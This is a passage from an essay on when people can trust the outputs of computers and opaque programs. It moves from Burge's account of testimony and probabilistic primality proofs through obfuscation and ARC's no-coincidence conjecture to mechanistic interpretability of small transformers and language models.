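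Burge's change of mind was about testimony, and what it means for computers depends on what the computer prints. Suppose the printout is the single line "65,537 is prime". A reader with no other evidence has to rely on the fact that this machine printed this line, and knows that fact only by looking. Burge's reason for his retraction applies here just as it does to Rick. But if the machine prints a complete proof that the reader can follow, the page is more like the diagram, because the reader can rely on their own understanding of the proof, wherever it came from. The reducibility results in the four-colour proof were much closer to the single line, since nobody could follow the calculations behind them. So on Burge's revised principles, knowledge of the theorem that depends on those results seems at least slightly empirical.

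Computers also raise a problem that Rick does not face. Burge originally held that a listener can get knowledge from testimony only if somebody earlier in the chain had it. Sally knew that 65,537 is prime, but before the computers ran, nobody knew that every configuration on Appel and Haken's list was reducible. Graham notes that Burge later relaxed this condition, so that the chain need not include anyone who knows the result as long as it is still a good route to the truth. A correct calculation seems to qualify, even if nobody followed it.

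It is unclear who or what the "rational source" of a printout is. In their summary, Duede and Davey say only that the program automates human reasoning, which suggests that the source is the people who devised the methods and wrote the code. The machine would then not need a mind, though they don't rule out that it has one. Graham explains that, on Burge's original account, someone who understood a statement could know a priori that somebody had made it, because there are no assertions without an asserter, but could not know who. A reader would have to find out by other means whether to credit the machine, its makers or both.

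With Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up whole conversations in a table, the rational source of a reply is the programmer who thought of it. ELIZA is a harder case because its maker, though rational, did not think of the particular sentences it printed or vouch for them. Its question about the boyfriend was intelligible even though its maker had not thought of it, so the first of Burge's three steps would mislead a user.

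On Burge's account, people who are fooled in this way are not unreasonable. Malmgren points out that, on Burge's view, even a vivid hallucination of somebody speaking could give a person some warrant to believe what they seemed to hear. But this entitlement is easily lost. Someone who reads a program's code and discovers that it assembles sentences without regard to their truth loses the entitlement, because they now have a stronger reason not to accept those sentences. Inspection can therefore matter a great deal to someone who accepts outputs on trust, even if they never use it to check individual outputs.

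### A test that a composite number can pass

Mathematicians expect a proof before they publish a result in their journals, rather than relying on the Acceptance Principle. They generally reject one kind of evidence that can be stronger than many proofs. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in a series of papers from 1997 that they have no good reason to reject it.

His main example was the Miller–Rabin test, which gives evidence that a number is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) without searching for its divisors. The number 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. One round of the test on 91 works like this:

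1. Choose a number from 2 to 89 at random.
2. Raise it to the power 45, which is half of 91 − 1.
3. Divide the result by 91 and look at the remainder. If it is 1 or 90, then 91 passes the round. If it is anything else, 91 is composite, meaning that it has smaller divisors.

The test works because of two facts about primes. If 91 were prime, then raising the chosen number to the power 90 would have to leave a remainder of 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. The power 90 is the square of the power 45, and when one divides by a prime, only numbers with a remainder of 1 or of one less than the prime have squares that leave 1. Choosing 2 gives a remainder of 57, which proves that 91 is composite. Choosing 10 gives 90, so 91 passes that round. (For some numbers the test also looks at smaller powers, but the idea is the same.)

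Only 16 of the 88 possible choices let 91 pass. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the choices let it pass. The probability that such a number passes *k* random rounds is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ, or about 9 in 10 trillion for 20 rounds.

This isn't yet the probability that a number which has passed is composite, because that also depends on how likely it was to be composite in the first place. The two are related as follows:

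odds that it is composite, after *k* passes ≤ (1/4ᵏ) × odds that it is composite, before the test

Someone who first thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the number being prime should, after 20 passes, put the chance that it is composite below one in a billion.

### Fallis's challenge

Fallis asked what such a result lacks that accepted proofs have. It can't be certainty, because some accepted proofs aren't certain either. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra, has a proof of around 10,000 pages by dozens of mathematicians. No one person has been able to follow all of it, and it almost certainly contains some invalid steps. Easwaran says there is good reason to think these can be repaired, but hardly enough to bring the chance of error below one in a billion.

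Perhaps an ordinary proof guarantees its conclusion if nobody has made a mistake, whereas Miller–Rabin can give the wrong answer through bad luck alone. Fallis replied that published proofs often leave out steps, so even reading one without error doesn't guarantee its conclusion. For example, when Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, he relied on the claim that an earlier proof of his could be carried out inside a formal system, and nobody published the full argument until decades later.

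Fallis also did not think that the difference could be a priori warrant. If the results of long calculations count as a priori even though they depend on paper, blackboards and computers, he saw no reason why the result of a Miller–Rabin test should not.

### Steps that convince without trust

Easwaran granted all of this for the sake of argument and proposed a different property, transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of its conclusion just by considering its steps. The sequence of statements is the whole proof, and "nothing about the method by which the propositions were generated is essential". A transferable proof can have gaps, as long as they don't keep experts from being convinced.

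The Miller–Rabin test fails this requirement. Suppose an author tests 91 and reports five rounds, using the numbers 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. The remainders are 1, 90, 90, 1 and 90, so 91 passes every time. A reader can check each calculation, find no mistake, and wrongly conclude that 91 is prime. Five randomly chosen numbers would all let 91 pass only about once in 5,000 attempts, but the author picked these deliberately, and the reader can't tell that from the arithmetic.

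If an author made that confession, her calculation would no longer count as evidence, even though every line of it stayed the same. An honest author is in a better position than her readers, because she knows how she chose her numbers and they have only her word for it.

Easwaran argues that fixing a public list of numbers in advance, perhaps from the digits of π, would not remove the need for trust, because an author could choose the number to be tested to suit the list. For example, 3,215,031,751 is composite (151 × 751 × 28,351), but it passes the rounds that use 2, 3, 5 and 7. A longer list would make such a number harder to find, but readers would still have to assume that the author had not looked for one.

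Transferability benefits a community more than it benefits any one person, and a mathematician working alone would have no use for it. When everyone publishes transferable proofs, later readers can find old mistakes, and nobody needs special authority. Easwaran was mainly describing what mathematicians accept, and left open whether they should insist on transferability.

### Running the test again

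Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied that readers don't need to trust the author's random choices, because they can make their own. An author can announce that 2^6,972,593 − 1, a number with about two million digits, is prime, and invite readers to run Miller–Rabin for as many rounds as they like. How she picked the numbers for her own test is a fact about how she reached her result, like her having first proved a lemma in a different way, and nobody expects to verify such facts just by thinking about them.

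Jackson also argued that ordinary proofs leave readers work to do. A proof may contain the unexplained claim that 3/10 is less than 4/13. One reader will check it by cross-multiplying and comparing 39 with 40, while another will compare decimals. If readers can choose how to fill this gap, he saw no reason to forbid them from filling a gap with random trials, unless one has already decided that deduction is better.

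He is right that a reader can become convinced in this way without trusting the author. But that reader has obtained a new test result, and if she publishes it, the next reader has only her word for how she chose her numbers. Easwaran had anticipated the suggestion and said that something passes from author to reader, but not the same proof. He compared probabilistic proofs to laboratory experiments, which other people can reproduce. The two disagree more about whether mathematics should settle for this than about what readers can do.

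Another of Fallis's examples shows the likeness to an experiment. The problem is to find out whether a network of one-way links has a route that visits every point exactly once. A mathematician can represent the links by strands of DNA that join only where a route could continue, mix a great many copies, and filter out every strand that doesn't visit each point once. If nothing remains, there is almost certainly no such route. The intermediate stages are chemical reactions, so nobody can check them as one checks an inference. In many computer proofs, by contrast, the intermediate states represent statements that follow from earlier ones, and a reader can check any stretch.

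### Proofs with mistakes in them

The philosopher William D'Alessandro objects to transferability for a different reason. Mathematicians often accept proofs that contain real mistakes. For example, Camille Jordan gave a proof that a closed curve that doesn't cross itself divides the plane into exactly two regions. For some time mathematicians thought the proof was hopelessly flawed, but many now regard its flaws as modest and repairable. A reader can't become convinced by the steps alone if some of them are wrong and fixing them takes ingenuity.

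D'Alessandro therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that a proof be corrigible. It must be correct in outline, and experts in the field must be able to repair its mistakes with methods they already have. Being repairable alone is not enough, because no journal would publish the muddled lines of a student who half remembers a textbook proof, even though a calculus teacher could repair them.

This fits the four-colour proof, whose many slips were easy to repair. It also leaves Easwaran's point about Miller–Rabin intact. D'Alessandro still wants every step to be open to checking, but doesn't require every step to be correct as written. But mistakes in a program are harder to excuse, because someone who corrects one may have to run the program again to find out whether the conclusion still follows, while in an ordinary proof they can often see that it does.

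### What passes from one reader of a program to another

For programs, the dispute is about what people can learn by reading the code, what they can learn by running it again, and what they still have to trust. The answers differ even between two versions of the same test. Many programs generate their "random" numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule, so if the author publishes that value, readers can reproduce her choices exactly.

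| Program | Reading it can show | Running it again can show | Readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check that four-colour configurations are reducible | A machine that follows the program will approve only reducible configurations | The program approves every configuration on the list | Their own compiler and hardware |
| Miller–Rabin with new random choices | A composite number will rarely pass if the choices are random | The number passes again, with different choices | Their own computer and source of random numbers |
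| Miller–Rabin with a published starting value | The same | The number passes with the author's choices | Their own computer, and the author's word that she did not search for a convenient starting value |

The last entry is a serious problem when there are few rounds. An author who wanted 91 to pass five rounds would need to try only about 5,000 starting values, which a computer could do in moments. Repeating the run exactly can expose a false report of what the program printed, but it can't show whether the author selected what to report.

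The first row is the closest a computer comes to a transferable proof. Easwaran thought computer proofs are transferable in principle, because readers who have the code can presumably see as well as the author that it does what she claims, and can then run it. He considered the case less clear than that of ordinary proofs, since readers never go through a sufficient proof and still rely on a machine. He also noted that journals treated computer proofs as borderline. The *Annals of Mathematics*, for instance, had a policy on computer-assisted proofs of "exceptionally important" theorems, which suggested to him that it would not accept them for less important ones.

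His argument depends heavily on the assumption he marks with "presumably", because a program can be hard to verify. Readers who can't tell what the code does can run it repeatedly, but they will learn only that it prints the same thing each time.

### Whether the warrant needs a mind

Suppose a storm scatters a printer's type, which by chance spells out a correct proof that 65,537 is prime. A reader who follows the proof has as much reason to believe the conclusion as if Sally had written it. Easwaran's account predicts this, because only the reader's mind matters to a transferable proof.

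Suppose the type spells out only "65,537 is prime". On Burge's account, a reader who knew nothing of the storm would still be entitled to believe it, because it looks like a message from a rational source. But it has no such source, and nothing connects it with the truth. The reader's belief would therefore not be knowledge, though it would be warranted and true. For Rick to know, whatever produced Sally's words must make them a reliable guide to the truth.

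Both accounts can be right, because people accept mathematics in both ways. Easwaran recognises that mathematicians rely on testimony outside their own specialities and want to check everything only in the core of their own research. A number theorist may insist on following each step of a proof about primes but take a colleague's word for a result in set theory.

Even where Burge's account applies, it gives mental states a smaller role than one might expect. Rick doesn't have to form any belief about Sally's reasoning, because his entitlement does not depend on his being able to explain it. Even if her rationality helps make it reasonable for him to believe that 65,537 is prime, it does not explain why she mentioned that number. Similarly, people reading a printout may have a reason to accept it because its source is rational, but they would need to know something else to explain why the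 program printed it.

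## Programs that can be read but not understood (2001–2026)

Someone who wants to know why a program printed a particular line can usually find out by reading the program. ELIZA's replies came from a short list of patterns. The four-colour programs used a method their programmers could state, even though nobody could follow the run. But someone can read every weight in a trained neural network and still have no idea why it produced one word rather than another.

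Rice's theorem rules out a general method for working out what programs do. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that people still knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work. People don't choose a neural network's weights one by one, so they don't start out with that knowledge.

### What makes a process opaque

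Philosophers call such a process opaque, and many start from Paul Humphreys's 2004 definition. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. Opacity therefore depends on the person. Euclid's algorithm is opaque to a young child until the child learns enough arithmetic. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to someone if, given their nature, they could never know all of those elements.

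In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two ways a person can fail to check a computation. The person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too quickly, or may have a complete record but too little time to check it all. A programmer who knows a machine's circuits can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world" without working out again how the machine adds two digits each time. No one can do this for much longer programs, and Durán and Formanek accept that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people.

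Durán and Formanek also report an objection from Julian Newman, who blamed opacity on poor software engineering. He argued that if programmers build software from well-separated modules, people can find and correct its errors part by part. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering creates some opacity too, because a module hides its details from the programmers who use it. Newman's remedy still seems good for software that people write, but it does little for a neural network's weights, because training adjusts them together and nobody decides what each one should do.

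### A clerk with 4,400 years to spare

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A "dense" model uses every weight for every token, with roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a dense model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion operations per token. Turing's clerk could do all of them with pencil and paper. At one operation a second, without sleep, the clerk would need about 4,400 years to produce one token and about 1.3 million years to produce an answer of 300 tokens.

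Any competent reader could check any one of those operations. Suppose the model continued "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". The clerk's record would end with a list of scores, one for each token the model can produce, and "Canberra" would have the highest. The record would show which sums led to that score, but the clerk could not tell from it whether "Canberra" would still have scored highest if the prompt had been in French, or if an earlier sentence had mentioned the Sydney Opera House. To find out, the clerk would have to repeat the calculation with the new text.

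The trace of Euclid's algorithm has the same limit, but its reader knows what a remainder is and can see roughly what the algorithm is doing from four pairs of numbers. A typical line in the network's trace might multiply 0.0183 by −1.2047, and the reader has no idea what either number stands for. A faster clerk would have the same problem. The trace explains the token only by listing everything that led to it, and doesn't show which features of the prompt mattered or what would have changed the answer.

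The second step of the argument, that programs are like proofs, is therefore weaker here than it was for Euclid's algorithm. The record proves that these weights turn this prompt into "Canberra", but not that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Euclid's algorithm has a separate proof that its answers are right. Nobody can prove the same of the network as a whole, because nobody has precisely specified what counts as a sensible continuation of a text.

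### Algorithm, code and run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), separated three things that a person might know about a program: its algorithm, how its code carries the algorithm out, and what happened when a particular machine ran it on particular data. The four-colour programs, the procedure that trains a network and the trained network itself compare as follows:

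| | Four-colour programs | Training procedure | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Known | Known | Mostly unknown |
| How the code carries it out | Readers can work it out | Readers can work it out | Mostly unknown, although the code that runs the weights is readable |
| A particular run | Too long to follow | Too long to follow | Easy to record, too long to follow |

The training procedure is simple enough to work through by hand for a network with one weight. Suppose the network multiplies its input by the weight, and an input of 2 should give 6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, which is too low by 4, so the squared error is 16. The procedure calculates how fast the squared error changes as the weight changes. Here the rate is −16, so raising the weight lowers the error. The procedure then raises the weight by a tenth of the rate's magnitude, from 1 to 2.6, which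 brings the output to 5.2. The next step takes the weight to 2.92 and the output to 5.84, and later steps bring the weight closer to 3.

Training a large network applies much the same rule to billions of weights and a vast amount of text. Students of machine learning often write the training procedure themselves. But the rule adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error, and the finished file doesn't record why a change helped. Someone who understands the procedure can therefore explain why the network got better at predicting text, but not how it predicts text.

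Knowing the arithmetic the trained network performs doesn't explain why it produced "Canberra". The network multiplies, adds, applies a simple function, and repeats, and a defender of inspection might reply that the algorithm is therefore known. That is true at one level of detail, but it is equally true of a network with random weights, which produces gibberish.

Understanding a program is not always enough to know what happened in a particular run, because the hardware can affect the result. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10,000,000,000,000,000 changes nothing. Subtracting the large number afterward gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Different chips may add up a neural network's long sums in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two machines and, occasionally, a different word.

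### Programs that people scramble on purpose

No one designs networks to be hard to understand, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to give programs that property deliberately, a practice called obfuscation. An obfuscated program gives the same outputs as the original, but its text is supposed to hide how it works.

Ideally, the text would reveal nothing that a user couldn't learn by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, describes the result that ended this hope. Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve the ideal for every program, because some programs give something away when someone applies them to their own code. In a simplified version of the proof, a program contains a password and a code word, each 100 digits long, as well as a secret. It accepts two kinds of input:

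- Given a number, it returns the code word if the number is the password, and 0 if not.
- Given the text of a program, it runs that program on the password, and returns the secret if the result is the code word.

Someone who can only try inputs has practically no chance of obtaining the secret, since they would have to guess a 100-digit number. But someone who has the program's text can give the program that text as input. However thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled the text, it still describes a program that turns the password into the code word, so the program outputs the secret. Having the text therefore lets someone learn more than they could by trying inputs alone, even if they don't understand any of it.

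Cryptographers then turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Suppose someone writes two programs that find the greatest common divisor of any two numbers up to 1,000, one using Euclid's algorithm and the other slowly counting down through possible divisors. They pad the programs to the same size and running time, then obfuscate both. A reader could check every instruction in the obfuscated versions but could not feasibly tell which one came from Euclid's algorithm.

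The security of these schemes depends on unproved assumptions. A typical one is that no computer can feasibly recover a hidden list of numbers from a large set of equations when some of them are wrong. According to *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025), cryptographers have recently built indistinguishability obfuscation from well-founded assumptions, but a quantum computer could break these constructions. Some alternatives aim to withstand quantum computers by using lattice problems, which quantum computers are not known to solve. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that these lattice-based candidates all need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

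Even established cryptography can turn out weaker than people thought. Torpey (2026) reports in *Here Are the Best Guesses About the Undisclosed Encryption Flaws* that Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses matter for obfuscation.

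The more conservative schemes are also useless in practice, because a program obfuscated with one would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) explains in detail a faster design that relies on less tested assumptions and is still too slow to use. So anyone is unlikely to encounter a large network obfuscated this way soon. But the theory gives reason to think that a person can have a program's complete text and be able to check each instruction, yet have no feasible way to discover its method. The third step of the argument therefore can't rely on the assumption that reading a program is enough to explain its outputs.

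### The no-coincidence conjecture

Training isn't designed to hide anything, so one might hope that a network's remarkable behaviour leaves identifiable signs in its weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on understanding AI systems mathematically, has tried to state a version of this hope exactly.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation, and Gowers's principle implies that there would be one. The explanation would only have to make the fact unsurprising, not prove it.

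Eric Neyman set out the exact version in February 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which are programs made of simple gates that turn a string of bits (0s and 1s) into another string of the same length and never turn two inputs into the same output. Let *C* be such a circuit for strings of 3*n* bits. *C* has the property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a checking program *V* that takes a circuit *C* and a string of advice π, always finishes in polynomial time (a time limited by some fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

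- For every *C* that has property *P*, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no string π makes *V* accept.

A small case shows why property *P* would be an outrageous coincidence. If *n* is 10, the circuit handles 30-bit strings, about a million of which end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs as if at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we should expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, and in general it is roughly *e* to the power −2ⁿ.

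Some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and the advice could point this out. But the advice need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the others. When *n* is 10, only about 1,000 essentially different cases remain, and the chance that none of them violates the property rises to about 37%. The checker has to accept such circuits based on their structure, because some of them will have the property, although most won't.

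That tolerance for error is essential. If the second condition covered all circuits without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, among other things, that a short proof exists whenever no input to a circuit produces a given result. Alignment Research Center researchers believe their weaker version because the checker only has to detect that a circuit isn't typical in a relevant way.

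As of early December 2026, nobody had published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of AI-written papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from that set, and the conjecture is not among them. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

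An AI model did settle a related conjecture. One can estimate a program's average output by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results, or by working from its text without assuming that untried inputs resemble tried ones. Another ARC principle is that some method of working from the text always does at least as well as sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, had conjectured that working from the text could always do strictly better, in a sense they made precise. After they had spent about six months on the topic, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they confirmed in the proof checker Lean. They think the counterexample does not refute the original principle and is only slight evidence against it.

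The no-coincidence conjecture has less direct implications for neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) argue that if the conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate checker, this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the conjecture is false, incomprehensible circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

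Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks with random weights, which is closer to real systems. Its surprising property is that a chosen set of inputs never produces an output whose numbers are all negative. This would be a coincidence only if a random network's outputs for different inputs were nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this independence depends on the function that each unit applies to its total. A common choice, which replaces negative numbers with 0, makes different inputs look more alike with each layer. Subtracting about 0.4 from the function's result prevents this by making the result average 0 over typical inputs.

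A trained network isn't random. Even if the conjecture is true, it might be of little use to a reader, because it would establish that a short explanation exists without providing a way to find it. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating a reversible circuit by making many small random changes that never alter what it computes. If this works, someone could apply it to the circuit that flips every bit and produce one that looks random. The original circuit and a list of the changes would still be a short explanation, and a checker could replay the changes to verify it. A reader who had only the final circuit might never find that explanation.

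For a similar reason, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to watch networks while they train. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer says that if somebody obfuscated a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case, but that an observer could note structure as training adds it. He also admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice. The explanations ARC hopes for are meant for programs to use rather than for people to understand, so they might one day give someone a reason to rely on a network's behaviour without making that behaviour any more intelligible.

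### Accepting outputs because they are reliable

Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in accepting a program's outputs without understanding the program, a view they call computational reliabilism. They reject the requirement that a person survey a computation to be justified in believing its result because, if most computations are opaque, hardly anyone would be justified in believing a weather forecast. Instead, people may believe the results of a computer simulation if the process that produced them is reliable, and evidence of reliability can come from outside the program. They list four sources: testing the program against mathematics and data, checking whether different models agree, the record of earlier successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

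In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning, arguing that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that usually gives true outputs. Durán compares this with trusting a microscope, whose users rely on the laws of optics, on how its makers built and calibrated it, and on a scientific community that can accept or reject what they report seeing. As in Burge's account, people can have warrant without being able to retrace the reasoning behind a result, but Durán requires more evidence about the source.

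Durán argues that high accuracy in tests is not enough to justify believing a program's outputs. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them from other people. By their measure, it was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it with the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán holds that Wu and Zhang still had no justification for inferring from anyone's face that they were a criminal. He thinks looking inside the network would not have helped either, because it would be circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it.

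He is probably right about this network, but the charge of circularity is too broad. Someone who justifies an answer by examining Euclid's algorithm also cites the steps that produced it, but this isn't circular, because a separate proof shows that those steps work. The face classifier's problem is that no such argument links the shape of a mouth to a crime. Inspection might even have helped show this. If the two groups' photographs came from different cameras, for example, someone who found that the network was responding to the cameras would have had good reason to reject its outputs.

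A more general objection is that a program can be reliable over one range of cases and not over another. Suppose a network adds three-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time but twelve-digit numbers only 10% of the time. Whether its answer to a particular long sum came from "a reliable algorithm" depends on whether we count that sum among all sums, most of which may be short, or only among long ones. People know that length matters in sums, but when an opaque network does other tasks, they may not know which differences between cases matter, so they can't tell whether a new case falls within the range where the network has proved reliable. Someone who understands a program's method can often predict where it will fail.

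Durán can reply that good practice includes testing a program on the kinds of case it will meet. This is sound advice, but the justification for accepting the program's outputs is then only as good as the testers' guesses about what matters. Testing also addresses only the half of step 3 that is about accepting outputs. Readers may have good reason to believe a reliable forecast of rain without knowing why the program predicted it.

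### Explaining networks as we explain people

Researchers had developed tools that give short, understandable reasons for a neural network's decisions, but critics complained that these reasons were incomplete and sometimes didn't match what the network computed. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), John Zerilli questioned the standard the critics applied and thought the tools were broadly on the right track. A loan officer who turns down an applicant might say that his income is too low. People don't expect her to describe what her neurons did, even though people often give partial or mistaken accounts of their own decisions.

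In earlier work, Zerilli and colleagues had connected this with Dennett's intentional stance, arguing that people justify actions to one another by citing reasons and aims, and that justifications of a machine's decisions should take the same form. This reverses the fourth step of the argument, that inspection makes mental-state explanation unnecessary. If inspection can't explain what a network does, explanations modelled on those we give of people may be the best available, and McCarthy's point that beliefs can be easier to understand than a program's listing is stronger than it was in 1979.

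One tool of the kind Zerilli was defending is LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single case. In an example Durán discusses, a program predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and a lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can understand this at once and compare it with what she knows about flu.

But the simple model can match the network's predictions for this patient and everyone with similar symptoms, and still work quite differently. Suppose the network has learned to recognise records from a clinic that mostly sees flu patients. If LIME is given only symptoms as features, its explanation will leave out the clinic. The doctor would find the explanation convincing because it matches her own reasoning, and would be surprised when the network missed an obvious case of flu at another clinic.

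The comparison with people is too weak here to support Zerilli's argument. A loan officer who rejects an applicant for having a low income can expect her colleagues to ask why she approved somebody who earned less. Her colleagues also know from their own experience roughly how people weigh such things and how they tend to deceive themselves, but nobody has experience of being a network. A doctor who wants to rely on LIME's report therefore has to check it partly by experiment, for instance by changing the clinic on the record while keeping the symptoms the same, to see whether the prediction changes.

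## What researchers find inside trained networks (2023–2026)

A doctor can experiment on a network's inputs, for example by changing the clinic on a patient's record. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also experiment on the network's internals. They switch off parts of a trained network, or overwrite the numbers passing through it, and see how the output changes. They hope to find the algorithm that training produced, and they have come closest in small networks that do arithmetic.

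### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). This is addition on a clock face with hours numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, which it could not have achieved by memorising the training answers.

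From the weights, the researchers worked out this method:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *k* × *a*/113 of a full turn, which the network represents by the angle's sine and cosine.
2. Combine these using school trigonometry, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, to get the sine and cosine of the two angles added together.
3. For each possible answer *c*, rotate back by the angle for *c* and take the cosine. This gives cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.
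4. Do this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the results, and choose the answer with the highest total.

With a single frequency, a wrong answer could score almost as high as the right one. For 100 + 20, the right answer, 7, gets a cosine of 1 at frequency 14, and the wrong answer 15 gets 0.998. But at frequency 35, 15 gets −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores about 1.4.

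The five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed them, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. These experiments are better evidence than the method's neatness, because they could have shown that the network was also doing something else.

Like the tiled-floor picture of Euclid's algorithm, this explanation shows why the network can be right about a pair it wasn't trained on, and it doesn't mention beliefs. But it is only approximate, and it doesn't prove how often the network is right.

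### From an explanation to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an explanation of how a network works into a proof of its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

In a transformer, a mechanism called attention sets how much each item in the input contributes to the result. In these networks, increasing a number by 1 multiplied its weight in this calculation by about 3.4. The network then copied whatever received the most attention. If the input is 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 should still get slightly more than half of the attention, so the network should output 50.

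The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates an accuracy that a given network is certain to reach. The simplest is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs. The other strategies save work by using what the researchers had learned about the mechanism, and assume that the parts they did not understand always do as much harm as possible. Three strategies compare as follows:

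| Proof | Knowledge of the network it uses | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Which parts matter, and how they fit together | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, that attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. To cover the input 12, 50, 31, 7, it checks inputs made from 50 (the largest), 7 (the last) and at most one of the others. If the network gets all of those right, it provably gets the original input right too.

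Checking every input by brute force gives the strongest guarantee about the network's answers but doesn't explain them. Shorter proofs need an explanation of the network, and they guarantee less because that explanation doesn't quite match the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate one should allow a strong guarantee and a simple one should allow a short proof.

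The method may not work for large networks. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated several parts of a network at once, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst way the errors could combine, so it guaranteed almost nothing. The errors did not combine that way in practice, but the researchers suspect that there is often no short, understandable explanation for this.

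### Tracing a step in a language model

Researchers have traced how large language models produced particular outputs, but nobody has explained a whole one as thoroughly as these small networks. The best-known examples are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024.

Neurons in language models often seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word or a sum that ends in 5. The researchers then drew a diagram of which features had activated which others as the model produced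 an output.

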